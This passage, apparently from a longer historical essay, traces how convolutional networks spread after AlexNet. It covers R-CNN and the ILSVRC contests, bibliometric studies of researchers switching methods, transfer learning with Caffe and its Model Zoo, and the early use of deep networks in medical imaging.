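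On PASCAL VOC 2007, fine-tuning raised mAP from 46.2% to 54.2%. Before fine-tuning, the network had never trained on a PASCAL image, yet its features still beat the deformable part model's 33.7% by more than 12 points. When the group removed the sixth and seventh layers, which hold most of the weights, mAP without fine-tuning fell only two points, to 44.2%. Most of what carried over from ImageNet was therefore in the convolutional layers. Fine-tuning improved the later layers much more than the convolutional ones, which suggests that the early features were general and the later ones needed adapting.

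The result answered the workshop's main question, but R-CNN had learned from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs that the UVA system never used. The experiments do not show how much of the 15-point difference came from the network and how much from the extra data. The group believed that the network could not have learned from the PASCAL images alone.

Convolutional networks varied widely in how well they detected objects. The organisers added a detection task with 200 categories to ILSVRC in 2013, and most of the entries used networks. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists the winner, a team from Amsterdam, at 22.6% mean average precision (mAP). A team entered as Toronto A used networks and scored 11.5%, just ahead of a deformable part model at 10.5%, and another network scored 1.0%. After the contest, R-CNN reached 31.4% on the same test images, compared with 24.3% for the best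 earlier system, a sliding-window network called OverFeat.

### The contests of 2013 and 2014

The 2013 classification task showed that other groups could reproduce AlexNet. One team in six had used a convolutional network in 2012, and most of the 18 teams used one in 2013. A Berkeley team rebuilt AlexNet from the published description, entered it under the name decaf, and got a top-5 error of 19.2% with a single network, compared with 18.2% for the original. The team attributed the difference to leaving out the random colour shifts in training. Oxford's VGG group, which had entered Fisher vectors in 2012, reached 17.7% with a similar network that had fewer filters.

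Others were already doing much better than the original network. Matthew Zeiler, who had studied what the filters in such networks respond to, used that work to choose an improved design, which he entered as Clarifai. A single network had an error of 12.5%, and an average of several reached 11.7%. Each network trained for ten days on one GPU. Hand-designed features were still improving too. The best entry that used them had an error of 22.4%, almost four points better than the best such entry of 2012, but the gap to the winner, Clarifai, had grown to nearly 11 points.

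The table gives each year's best result among entries that used only the supplied training data. The classification and localisation columns show errors, so lower is better, while higher is better for detection.

| Year | Classification, top-5 error (%) | Localisation error (%) | Detection, mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4 | 34.2 | no such task |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 29.9 | 22.6 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 37.2 |

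GoogLeNet, a team from Google, won the 2014 classification task, and VGG came second with an error rate of 7.3%. Dotan and Milli note that nearly all the entries were deep networks by then. The winning error rate kept falling until the contest ended in 2017.

The teams that lost in 2012 changed their methods at different speeds. In 2013 Oxford submitted one entry based on Fisher vectors (23.1% error), one convolutional network (17.7%) and a combination of the two (15.2%). Its 2014 entries used only networks. The University of Tokyo, the runner-up in 2012, still used Fisher vectors in 2013 and had an error of 24.4%. ImageNet lists Tokyo's 2014 method as "FV-CNN", apparently a hybrid of Fisher vectors and a network, with an error of 18.3%.

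These results are also evidence that training does not usually get stuck in false valleys, since many groups trained working networks with different designs and software. Training still took skill. Several teams that described networks much like AlexNet had errors between 20% and 27%, and some of these networks did no better than Fisher vectors. One network in the 2013 list had an error of 99.5%, the same as random guessing, which could mean that training failed or that the submitted file was faulty. Researchers learned to make training work without understanding why it did, and five years after the workshop there was still no convincing theoretical proof that it should.

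### Measuring the shift

Contest entries come from a small group of enthusiasts. Two studies have tried to measure how a wider population of researchers responded.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) examines whether machine learning researchers who stuck to their earlier work did better or worse after deep learning arrived. It tracks 5,359 people who published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time, using their papers at those conferences from 2003 to 2022.

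Their measure of persistence compares a researcher's papers in one year with all that person's earlier ones. A language model trained on scientific papers converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing one new paper with thirty old ones would distort the result, so the program compares the new papers with an equal number of old ones drawn at random, and averages the similarity over 1,000 draws. Scores run from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. A researcher who switches from SVMs to deep networks but keeps working on the same problem will score lower than one who changes nothing.

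The outcome they call impact is a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference in the same year, from 0 to 100, averaged over each researcher's papers for that year. In simplified form, their model is

impact = β₁ · persistence + β₂ · persistence · D + controls + researcher effect + year effect

D is 0 before 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures how the link between persistence and impact changed. The researcher effect accounts for anything constant about a person, such as general ability, and the controls account for earlier performance and co-authors. The estimate of β₁ was close to zero, and the estimate of β₂ was −0.177, with a standard error of 0.052. From 2013 on, when a researcher's work in a given year was 10 points more similar to their past work, its citation rank tended to be about 1.8 points lower.

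Persistence had the opposite association with output, with ten more points corresponding to about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences after 2013. Learning a new method takes time, and people who kept to familiar topics could go on publishing. Researchers who had been prolific or worked in long-standing teams were slower to change, which may have been sensible because they had the most output to lose.

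The citation penalty for sticking with the old methods was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to −0.276 by 2022. Part of the penalty arises because papers on fashionable topics attract citations. When Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic, the coefficient shrank to −0.124. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent member of each pair ranked about one point lower on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

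The sample has a more basic limit for the history of computer vision. It is drawn from ICML and NeurIPS, which are general machine learning conferences, so it excludes anyone who published only at vision conferences. The main estimate uses only the 2,739 people in the cohort who published at one of the two conferences in years when they had earlier papers there for comparison. Many others, mostly junior researchers with few papers, stopped publishing there after 2012. Adding them back under a neutral assumption changed the estimate little.

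Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, did look at vision conferences. They sorted papers by whether an automatic tagging system had linked them to neural networks, then compared 2007–2011 with 2013–2017. Their estimate for each field is

effect = log₂(after/before, neural-network papers) − log₂(after/before, other papers)

The reported relative rise is 42% for computer vision, 35% for natural language processing, and between 4% and 6% for the other four fields. The formula subtracts base-2 logarithms, so a difference of 0.42 would mean that the growth factor for neural-network papers was 1.34 times that for other papers, a gap of 34% rather than 42%.

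This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other papers to estimate what would have happened to neural-network papers without the 2012 result. It works only if the two groups followed parallel trends before 2012. Ochiai and Matsuo tested this for 2002 to 2011, and every field except classical AI failed, including computer vision. If neural-network papers had already been growing 10% a year faster than the rest, six more years of the same trend would produce a 77% gap even if AlexNet had no effect. If they had been growing more slowly than the rest, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

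The two groups also affect each other, since a researcher who switches from Fisher vectors to neural networks adds a paper to one group and takes one from the other, which exaggerates the difference. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that neural networks spread further in vision than in most neighbouring fields, but not that the 2012 result caused a rise of any particular size. The 2013 contest entries are better evidence of a rapid change in vision, because many teams said they had started from the Toronto network.

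### Values, computing power and a shared dataset

Dotan and Milli argue that better results cannot fully explain why researchers switched. Some methods do well with few examples but improve slowly, while others start badly and overtake them once data is plentiful. Deep learning usually follows the second pattern, so which method looks better depends on how much data and computing power the test allows. In their view, the 2012 result not only favoured deep learning but also persuaded researchers to judge all methods in settings with abundant data and computing power, where deep learning does best.

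Dotan and Milli also argue that a preference for such settings is partly a social and political choice. Expensive hardware favours rich companies and universities, large datasets about people put privacy at risk, and long computations use a lot of energy. Researchers who rank methods by accuracy alone have in effect decided that these drawbacks do not count. Dotan and Milli claim only that researchers made this decision without noticing, not that it was wrong.

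Some evidence supports their point about concentration. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, counted authors' affiliations on 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were in AI, including three in computer vision. To estimate what would have happened without deep learning, they used the other 47 conferences, weighted to follow the AI conferences closely up to 2012. The table gives the difference between the actual and estimated number of papers per AI conference per year.

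| Authors' institution | Change in papers |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms (Fortune Global 500) | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2, not significant |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1, not significant |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

As a check, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the calculation for software engineering conferences, and then with a false starting date of 2009, and found no effect either time. The pattern after 2012 seems real, but its cause is less certain. They attribute it partly to unequal access to computing power, based on indirect evidence from the words in the papers' abstracts. Large firms also hired many AI researchers from universities in these years, held data that nobody else had, and saw commercial uses for the results. Any of these could have raised the firms' share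 of papers even if computing had been free.

Researchers also came to depend on one dataset. The 2014 detection task had a separate category that allowed outside training data, and almost every team that entered it used ILSVRC classification images or networks already trained on them. The Amsterdam team entered both categories and scored 35.4% with the extra images and 32.0% without. When nearly every system starts from the same photographs, any peculiarity in how people chose and labelled them can affect all the systems.

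There is still a strong case that the evidence alone justified the change. The sceptics had spent years tuning hand-designed features on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark far smaller than ImageNet. They asked in advance whether the network's advantage would extend to it, and within about a year it did, by a wide margin. On ILSVRC, both camps had the same training images, the organisers kept the test labels hidden, and groups with no stake in the Toronto network's success reproduced its results.

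The computing requirements were also modest at first. AlexNet trained on two video game cards, and the 2013 winner needed only one card per network. R-CNN in some respects needed less computing than the hand-designed UVA system, because it described each region with about 4,000 numbers instead of 360,000. Girshick and colleagues estimated that for a detector of 100,000 categories, R-CNN's classifiers would take up 1.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 134 gigabytes for the UVA system's.

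R-CNN still depended on a data-rich setting, as Dotan and Milli could point out, because it needed ImageNet to work on PASCAL VOC at all. But other groups could reuse the pretrained network, so they did not each have to collect a million labelled images. Dotan and Milli's argument applies better to later years, when the best results came to require far more computing. This is consistent with Ahmed and Wahed's estimates, in which large technology firms' gains were small until 2014 and grew most after 2016, when most vision researchers had already changed their methods.

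## How pretrained networks and free software carried the method to other fields

A hospital department or plant laboratory might have a few thousand labelled images. A network of AlexNet's size learns very little from so few if its weights start as random numbers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured the problem in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) by training such a network on the 1,000 ILSVRC categories with fewer and fewer photographs. Its first guess was right 55% of the time with up to 1,300 photographs per category, and 38% of the time with 250. With 100 per category, about 100,000 in all, it did no better than chance. The network had failed to converge, so other training settings might have helped, but a laboratory new to the method would have had to find them.

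Researchers got around this by starting from a network that someone else had already trained on ImageNet, as R-CNN did for object detection.

### Reusing a trained network

Caffe, a free software package from Berkeley, came with a tutorial on the procedure:

1. Download the weights of a network trained on the ILSVRC photographs.
2. Replace the last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a new one that has an output for each category of the new task. Its weights start as random numbers.
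3. Choose what to do with the other layers. Freezing them keeps their weights as they are, so that training changes only the new layer. Fine-tuning lets them change too, but at a much lower learning rate than the new layer.
4. Train on the new labelled images.

Training minimises the same loss in both cases. The seven layers that remain, with weights θ, turn an image xᵢ into 4,096 numbers, written f(xᵢ; θ). The new layer, with weights W and constants b, turns those numbers into scores for the new categories. If yᵢ is the correct label and there are N images,

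loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where p = softmax(W · f(xᵢ; θ) + b)

With frozen layers, θ stays at its downloaded value and training adjusts only W and b. Fine-tuning adjusts all three.

The tutorial's example sorts photographs into 20 styles, such as "Vintage" and "Romantic". AlexNet has 60,965,224 parameters, counting weights and constants. Dropping the 1,000-way layer removes 4,097,000 of them, leaving 56,868,224. The new 20-way layer adds 81,940 parameters (4,096 × 20 weights and 20 constants).

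| Method | Parameters trained | Parameters per image, with 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers | 81,940 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning | 56,950,164 | 28,475 |

For a task with two categories, such as healthy and diseased leaves, the frozen version would train only 8,194 parameters.

Caffe's developers fine-tuned the pretrained network on fewer than 2,000 photographs. After about five minutes on one GPU, it classified the style of 23.6% of new photographs correctly. The same network trained from random weights got 5.7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing among 20 styles. Its loss was 2.99, almost the same as the 3.00 (the natural logarithm of 20) that results from giving every style equal probability. The comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining, since five minutes is very little time to train a network from scratch. The pretrained network also overfitted badly. Its training loss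 fell to about 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label, yet it misclassified about three quarters of new photographs. With all 80,000 photographs and seven hours of training, accuracy rose to 39%.

An advantage of freezing the network is that it has to process each image only once. A researcher can then store the 4,096 numbers and train an ordinary linear classifier on them. Vision researchers already had such classifiers from the older method.

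### Early tests of frozen features

The Berkeley team that rebuilt AlexNet for the 2013 contest also tested how well the network's frozen layers worked on other benchmarks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of the sixth or seventh layer and compared them with the best published methods.

| Task | Best earlier method, accuracy (%) | Frozen features, accuracy (%) |
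|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 30 training images per category | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| 200 species of bird | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| 397 kinds of scene, 50 training images per category | 38.0 | 40.9 |

The gains are only two to three points, but the earlier methods were elaborate. The Caltech-101 and scene methods each combined several hand-designed features, and the bird method relied on labelled body parts. When Donahue and colleagues added a program that located the parts of the bird, accuracy on birds rose to 65.0%. They point out that the earlier Caltech-101 methods had not used a large outside database such as ImageNet.

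Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a laboratory in another field, because the training and test photographs came from different sources. The task was to recognise office objects in webcam pictures. A classifier trained only on product photographs from Amazon's website was right 54% of the time with the network's features and 11% with SURF, a hand-designed descriptor. Training instead on a small number of labelled webcam pictures gave 79%.

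Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, ran a broader set of tests at KTH, a university in Stockholm. They used OverFeat, a network that its makers had trained on the ILSVRC photographs and released, and took 4,096 numbers from its first fully connected layer. They then trained linear SVMs by minimising

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ · wᵀxᵢ, 0)

Here xᵢ holds the 4,096 numbers for an image, and yᵢ is +1 if the image belongs to the category and −1 otherwise. The classifier's score is wᵀxᵢ. An image that belongs to the category adds 0.7C to the loss if its score is 0.3 and nothing if its score is 1 or more. The first term keeps the weights w small, and C sets the balance between the two terms.

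The table compares the results with the best earlier methods that did not use a convolutional network. The results in the last column also use cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each image (16 versions in all) and a further rescaling of the features.

| Task | Best earlier method (%) | Frozen features (%) | With altered copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
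| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 species of bird | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as wearing a hat | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |

The simplest version did worse than competing methods on scenes, birds and flowers, and beat them only when the altered copies were added. Its win on PASCAL VOC is unsurprising because, as the group noted, ImageNet includes more or less all of the VOC categories. The features were weaker at finding other photographs of the same building or object. On a collection of Oxford buildings, they scored 68.0% even with extra processing, while the best system built on older descriptors scored 81.7%. They were slightly ahead on three of the five collections tested, however.

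Razavian and colleagues concluded that deep convolutional networks should be the primary candidate "in essentially any visual recognition task". They added that any new recognition method must be compared with generic network features and a simple classifier. Their datasets covered a wide range of ordinary photographs but no X-rays, microscope slides or crop diseases, so this advice went well beyond what they had tested.

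### Which layers transfer

Yosinski and colleagues tested how much of a trained network was useful for another task. They split the 1,000 ILSVRC categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first *n* layers of the A network, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those on B. They repeated this for every *n* from 1 to 7. The network trained entirely on B was right 62.5% of the time, and the new network should do as well if the copied layers are general.

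The first two layers passed this test almost perfectly, and the third caused only a slight loss of accuracy. From the fourth layer on, accuracy fell more clearly. The losses had two causes: later layers were specialised for the categories in A, and neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training. The group separated these effects with a control in which they copied layers from the B network, froze them and retrained the rest on B, so that the task did not change. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer, because the retrained upper layers could not recover their fit with the frozen ones. This accounted for most of the loss at layers three to five, and specialisation for most of it at layers six and seven.

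Fine-tuning removed the loss. Networks that started with layers from A and trained fully on B did 1.6 points better, on average, than networks trained only on B, and 2.1 points better when at least five layers came from A. Longer training does not explain the gain, because control networks trained for just as long on B alone did not improve in the same way.

The group also split the categories by meaning, into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. With seven frozen layers, accuracy dropped by 25 points, compared with 8 points for the random split. This was still better than using random filters, which reduced accuracy to near chance when used in the first three or more layers. Donahue and colleagues had found random weights about as good as hand-designed features on Caltech-101, so results on a small benchmark can greatly understate the value of training.

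The two halves of the split differ about as much as ImageNet allows, as a teapot does from a lizard, but both consist of colour photographs from the web. A chest X-ray differs more from either half than the halves do from each other. If the trend continues, frozen upper layers should suit X-rays even less well, which strengthens the case for fine-tuning. Liu, Long and colleagues later found in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) that successful transfer depends on the similarity of both the images and the labels. Medical imaging differs from ImageNet in both.

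### Code, trained weights and graphics cards

Krizhevsky released his GPU code, cuda-convnet, in December 2012, which let other groups train a similar network if they had the training photographs, a suitable graphics card and the patience to get it working. Caffe's core developers recall in the Embedded Vision Alliance's *The Caffe Deep Learning Framework* that many groups spent the spring and summer of 2013 adapting the code to reproduce AlexNet. Yangqing Jia and Jeff Donahue at Berkeley succeeded, and their group released the trained weights along with the DeCAF paper. Their software could run the network without a GPU, processing about 40 images a second on an eight-core machine.

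Jia then wrote a faster and more general package, Caffe, which his group released in December 2013. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) compared the package with the other software researchers were using.

| Software | Runs without a GPU | Runs on a GPU | Trains networks | Comes with trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| cuda-convnet | no | yes | yes | no |
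| decaf | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OverFeat | yes | no | no | yes |
| Theano/Pylearn2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Torch7 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Caffe's developers made this comparison and chose which features to compare, but Caffe was the only package on the list that offered everything a laboratory needed to fine-tune a trained network on its own GPU. Users could switch between an ordinary processor and a GPU by changing one setting, and could work in Python or MATLAB, which many scientists already knew.

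Caffe came with a version of AlexNet, and its developers soon added R-CNN and GoogLeNet. In 2014, Jia and colleagues restricted these trained networks to academic and non-commercial use, but the developers later released them for unrestricted use. Many of the ImageNet photographs may be under copyright. In Caffe's licence notes, the developers argue that this does not restrict use of the weights, because the files contain none of the pictures, but they do not guarantee it. A company or hospital could therefore use the trained networks without handling the photographs.

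In September 2014, Caffe's developers opened a public page, the Model Zoo, where users could post their trained networks. By early 2016, people had downloaded networks from it tens of thousands of times, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. The developers called easy sharing the key to Caffe's widespread adoption. The Model Zoo came to include networks for yeast cells and for biomedical and satellite images. When newer libraries replaced Caffe, the collections moved to them. Caffe2's *Model Zoo Overview* offers a selection of the original networks, and in 2018 Caffe2 became part of PyTorch, another free library.

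Graphics cards made the work practical. Yosinski and colleagues needed nine and a half days on one GPU to train each network from scratch, while Caffe's style example took seven hours of fine-tuning on a somewhat newer card. A laboratory with a small dataset did not need a GPU, since one pass through the tutorial's 2,000 photographs took about 100 seconds on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA, which made the cards and had a commercial interest in their use, donated some to the Caffe team and the Stockholm group. In 2014 it also worked with Caffe's developers on a library that made the software run faster on its chips.

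### Why a default network spreads

A researcher with 2,000 images could download Caffe's standard pretrained network with one command. Designing a network for the task would have taken considerable skill and days of training for each attempt. The standard network also tended to look good in comparisons, because the usual alternative was the same large network trained from random weights on very few images. Beating that alternative is weak evidence that the network suits the task. A smaller network designed for the images might do better than either, but researchers would have to build one to find out.

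Researchers have more reason to choose a default when many others already use it. Yosinski and colleagues knew that Zeiler and Fergus had found better filter sizes for the first layer, but they used Caffe's standard network so that other researchers could compare and extend their results. Razavian and colleagues also reinforced the default by demanding that every new method be compared with the same baseline, since even researchers with a different approach would then have to run the standard one.

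Users also inherited small decisions made for other purposes. Donahue and colleagues squashed each photograph into a square instead of cropping it and left out AlexNet's random colour shifts, and Yosinski and colleagues copied both choices. One Model Zoo contributor fine-tuned Caffe's network to recognise 102 kinds of flower, using settings modelled on those of the photographic style tutorial. The fine-tuned network classified 93% of 1,020 test images correctly.

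Flower photographs resemble those in ImageNet, which includes many plants, but other kinds of image may suit a pretrained network less well. If an X-ray image is 2,000 pixels wide and shows a nodule 20 pixels across, shrinking the image to the 224-pixel width that AlexNet accepts leaves the nodule about two pixels wide. AlexNet also takes three colour values per pixel, so a researcher using a greyscale image has to repeat each pixel's value three times. A researcher can change the input size or design a different first layer, but then has to give up some of the downloaded weights or adapt them.

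Shared defaults have benefits too. Caffe's team published the training recipe as well as the weights, so others could check how the team had made the network. Two laboratories that start from the same file can also compare results more easily. The early tests gave researchers good reason to try the default first, but much less reason to try nothing else, particularly with images unlike any in those tests.

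### When the methods appeared in scientific papers

Publication records show roughly when these methods reached the natural sciences. For *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026) searched four open-access publishers for terms such as "deep learning" and "pre-trained model". They kept natural-science papers that at least one other work had cited, and used a language model to classify the 6,956 whose text they could process. It classified 4,656 as using deep learning and 1,833 of those (39%) as reusing a pretrained network. The number of deep learning papers grew every year from 2012, and the number that reused a network grew every year from 2016. In 1,329 of the papers that reused a network, researchers had adapted it to a different task.

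| Field | Papers reusing a pretrained network |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology | 888 |
| Neuroscience | 416 |
| Agricultural and biological sciences | 357 |

A paper can count towards more than one field. The 39% is probably too high for science in general, because a search for "pre-trained model" is more likely to find papers that reuse one. The figure also covers networks of every kind, including those for text and proteins, so it is not the share of scientists who used ImageNet weights. Synovic and colleagues checked only 20 of the language model's answers by hand while developing its instructions, and stopped revising the instructions when agreement reached 90%.

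In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) collected 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 whose title or abstract mentioned any of 255 machine learning terms. The number grew steadily until about 2015 and then exponentially. Over the whole period, these papers made up 15% of publications in computer science, 6% in engineering, 5% in neuroscience and 3% in medicine. Medicine is such a large field that it still supplied 15% of the collection, more than any field except computer science and engineering.

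These shares depend heavily on what counts as machine learning. The 255 terms include logistic regression and linear regression, which long predate deep networks. Logistic regression is the most common term in the collection, appearing in 11% of publications, while "deep learning" appears in 4%. Much of medicine's 3% may therefore be conventional statistics. Conventional statistics are less likely to explain the change after 2015, because the two regression methods became less common from 2016 while deep learning grew quickly in every branch of science.

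Keyword searches also count papers that only discuss a method. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) tried to separate use from discussion in 227 million works published between 1960 and 2024. A language model extracted the sentences about the study's methods from each abstract, then decided whether any of those methods were AI. The researchers compared its answers with their own labels for 911 abstracts. They found exponential growth in AI use after 2015 in every domain they studied, so the jump does not just reflect more people writing about AI. This work was concentrated in a few topics with close ties to computer science.

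None of this measures how much of the growth came from the 2012 contest. The jump came about three years after AlexNet's win, which fits the time trained weights and usable software took to spread, but also fits other explanations. Synovic and colleagues list cheaper computing, more available GPUs and better libraries as possible causes of the growth they found. AlexNet's success encouraged some of these developments, including Caffe, so part of their effect is also an effect of the contest. Méndez Isla and colleagues trace the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, but they base this on earlier literature rather than their own counts.

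There is also no obvious comparison group among the sciences, because researchers in every field could download the same software at the same time. A count of papers that name ImageNet weights would measure more directly what other fields took from vision research. Synovic and colleagues recorded which networks each paper reused, so their data could be a starting point. Even that count would reflect the usefulness of the dataset and software as well as the influence of the contest, and it could not show how soon another group would have released a similar network if AlexNet had not won.

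## How deep learning entered medical imaging

Medical researchers began training convolutional networks 17 years before AlexNet. *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Litjens, Kooi and colleagues, 2017) traces the practice to 1995, when Lo and colleagues used a four-layer network to find nodules, small round growths that may be cancer, in chest X-rays. A review by Suzuki (2012) lists several such networks for lung nodules and for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer. Most of these networks only removed false alarms from the suspicious spots that another program had marked.

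*Differentiation Between Nodules and End-On Vessels Using A Convolution Neural Network Architecture* (Lin, Hasegawa and colleagues, 1995) describes one of these networks in detail. A blood vessel that runs parallel to the X-ray beam casts a small round shadow, much like a nodule's. Radiologists tell the two apart by comparing size with contrast, but ribs and other vessels often overlap the spot and make both hard to measure. An earlier program with hand-designed measurements had worked fairly well, but it had too many settings to adjust.

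The network took a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 22 mm across, and applied ten filters of 5 × 5 pixels. A single output unit gave a score between 0 (vessel) and 1 (nodule). The network had 15,931 adjustable parameters, compared with AlexNet's 61 million. The group rotated and mirrored 93 patches to make 744 for training, which took about three hours on a workstation.

They tested it on 66 other nodules and 46 other vessels and reported the AUC (area under the curve), now the usual measure in medical imaging. The AUC is the probability that a program scores a random positive case, here a nodule, higher than a random negative one, here a vessel. The test patches form 66 × 46 = 3,036 such pairs. The network's AUC of 0.99 means it ranked about 30 pairs wrongly, while an expert radiologist, with an AUC of 0.83, ranked about 500 wrongly.

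AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it does not measure how a program performs at the one a hospital would choose. At a threshold of 0.57, the network missed two nodules and mistook no vessels for nodules, giving it a sensitivity (the share of nodules it found) of 97% and a specificity (the share of vessels it correctly dismissed) of 100%. At 0.50, it found every nodule but mistook two vessels for nodules, which lowered its specificity to 96%.

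The comparison with the radiologist is weak evidence because only one radiologist took part and the group picked the patches by hand, avoiding the centre of the chest, where nodules are hardest to identify. Most researchers continued to design their own measurements and train a classifier on them. Many commercial products used the same approach.

### Two contests won before October 2012

In 2012, IDSIA, the Swiss group that had won the traffic sign contest, won two biomedical contests. Schmidhuber (2012), in *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, dates the wins to March and 10 September, about seven months and one month before the ImageNet result. Schmidhuber was on the team and has an interest in its being credited as first, but the contests' names and publications also place them in 2012.

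The March contest was about mapping the wiring of the brain. According to *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* (Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues, 2015), its organisers wanted help because the mapping took so much human labour. In one study, people had spent 20,000 hours tracing about 1,000 neurons in a piece of mouse retina 0.1 mm wide, even with software doing most of the work. The organisers released 30 electron microscope images of a fruit fly larva's nervous system, in which an expert had marked the boundaries between cells, and 30 test images whose boundaries they kept secret. Thirteen teams entered, and the winners had never worked with such images before.

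*Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images*, by Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues, describes their method. For each pixel, a network took the surrounding square, 65 or 95 pixels wide, as input and estimated the probability that the central pixel belonged to a membrane. Each pixel could serve as a training example, so 30 images yielded three million examples, half of them membrane pixels. The group averaged the outputs of four networks and ran them on four GTX 580 graphics cards, the same type of card used to train AlexNet.

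Only about 20% of the pixels in a real image are membrane, so networks trained on equal numbers of membrane and non-membrane pixels overestimated the chance that a pixel was membrane. Of the pixels they gave a 50% chance, only 18% were membrane, and the group corrected the outputs to match the actual rates. The final error in grouping pixels into cells was 0.048, compared with 0.065 for the nearest rival and 0.027 for a second human expert.

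In the September contest, programs had to find dividing cells in microscope slides of breast cancer. Doctors count these cells to judge how a tumour is likely to develop. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histopathology Images*, the training set had 35 images with 226 dividing cells, and the test set had 15 images with 101. IDSIA again classified each pixel from the patch around it. *Mitosis detection in breast cancer histology images with deep neural networks* (2013) reports that IDSIA won by a significant margin. IDSIA's F-score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that were correct, was 0.782.

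All 50 images came from five patients. *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation vs. Classification in Computational Pathology* points out that this small set did not account for differences in tissue and staining between patients. IDSIA also won a 2013 contest that used images from 23 patients, 12 for training and 11 for testing.

Convolutional networks were therefore already in use in medical imaging, and had already won contests there, before AlexNet's win. In electron microscopy, the field's own contest may have been enough to change practice. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues report that convolutional networks became a standard tool after it, and mention ImageNet as a parallel case. Litjens and colleagues, who cover medical imaging as a whole, call AlexNet's win the turning point. These accounts can both be right, because the IDSIA results reached a few specialists, while the ImageNet result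 convinced the much larger field from which medical researchers took their methods and software.

### From 2013 to 2017

Litjens and colleagues reviewed 308 papers that applied deep learning to medical images. Of these, 242 (79%) appeared in 2016 or January 2017. The survey's main search looked for "convolutional" or "deep learning" in titles and abstracts, so it could easily miss work from the 1990s, when Lin's group used the term "convolution neural network". This change in terminology cannot explain the jump in 2016, because the modern terms were in general use by then.

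At first, many medical researchers used deep networks that were not convolutional. The first papers on classifying whole examinations appeared in 2013 and dealt with brain scans, for instance of people with Alzheimer's disease. These groups trained their networks one layer at a time on unlabelled images before using any diagnoses, a method that had been popular since 2006. Convolutional networks then became the most common type, and 36 of the 47 papers on classifying examinations from 2015 to early 2017 used them.

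Researchers also changed how they used convolutional networks. The earliest studies downloaded a trained network, kept its weights fixed, and fed its outputs to an existing medical program, often alongside that program's hand-designed measurements. By 2017, most groups preferred end-to-end training, which adjusts every layer using the medical images. Some fine-tuned a downloaded network, and others started from random weights.

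Growth continued after the survey. *Medical deep learning* (Egger, Gsaxner and colleagues, 2020) found over 11,000 results for "deep learning" in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, with about 90% from the previous three years. *A scoping review of transfer learning research on medical image analysis* (Morid, Borjali and Del Fiol, 2020) counted only studies that classified medical images with an unmodified ImageNet network, and left out microscopy. It found 102 studies published between June 2012 and the start of January 2020, 85% of them after 2018. Medical researchers were therefore still reusing ImageNet networks seven years after the 2012 result.

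### Reasons for the delay

Litjens and colleagues consider the usual explanation for the delay, that medicine lacked data, only partly correct. Most Western hospitals had stored their scans digitally for at least a decade, and their archives held millions of images, but they lacked labels in a form that a training program could use. Radiologists record their findings as free text, and turning those reports into reliable labels is itself a research problem.

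ImageNet's organisers could pay anonymous workers to label pictures of dogs, but a medical group needs radiologists or pathologists, who may have to outline a tumour on every slice of a scan. Even these specialists disagree. For a widely used set of lung scans, four radiologists marked the nodules independently and then reviewed each other's marks. All four agreed on only about a quarter of the nodules.

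CT and MRI scans also differ from ImageNet pictures in being volumes, made up of stacked slices through the body, while ImageNet networks take flat images. A 3 × 3 filter has 9 weights per input map and a 3 × 3 × 3 filter has 27, so researchers cannot load the old weights directly into the new filter. Early groups avoided this problem by giving a two-dimensional network several slices, or cuts at different angles through the same spot, and one lung nodule system used up to nine such cuts.

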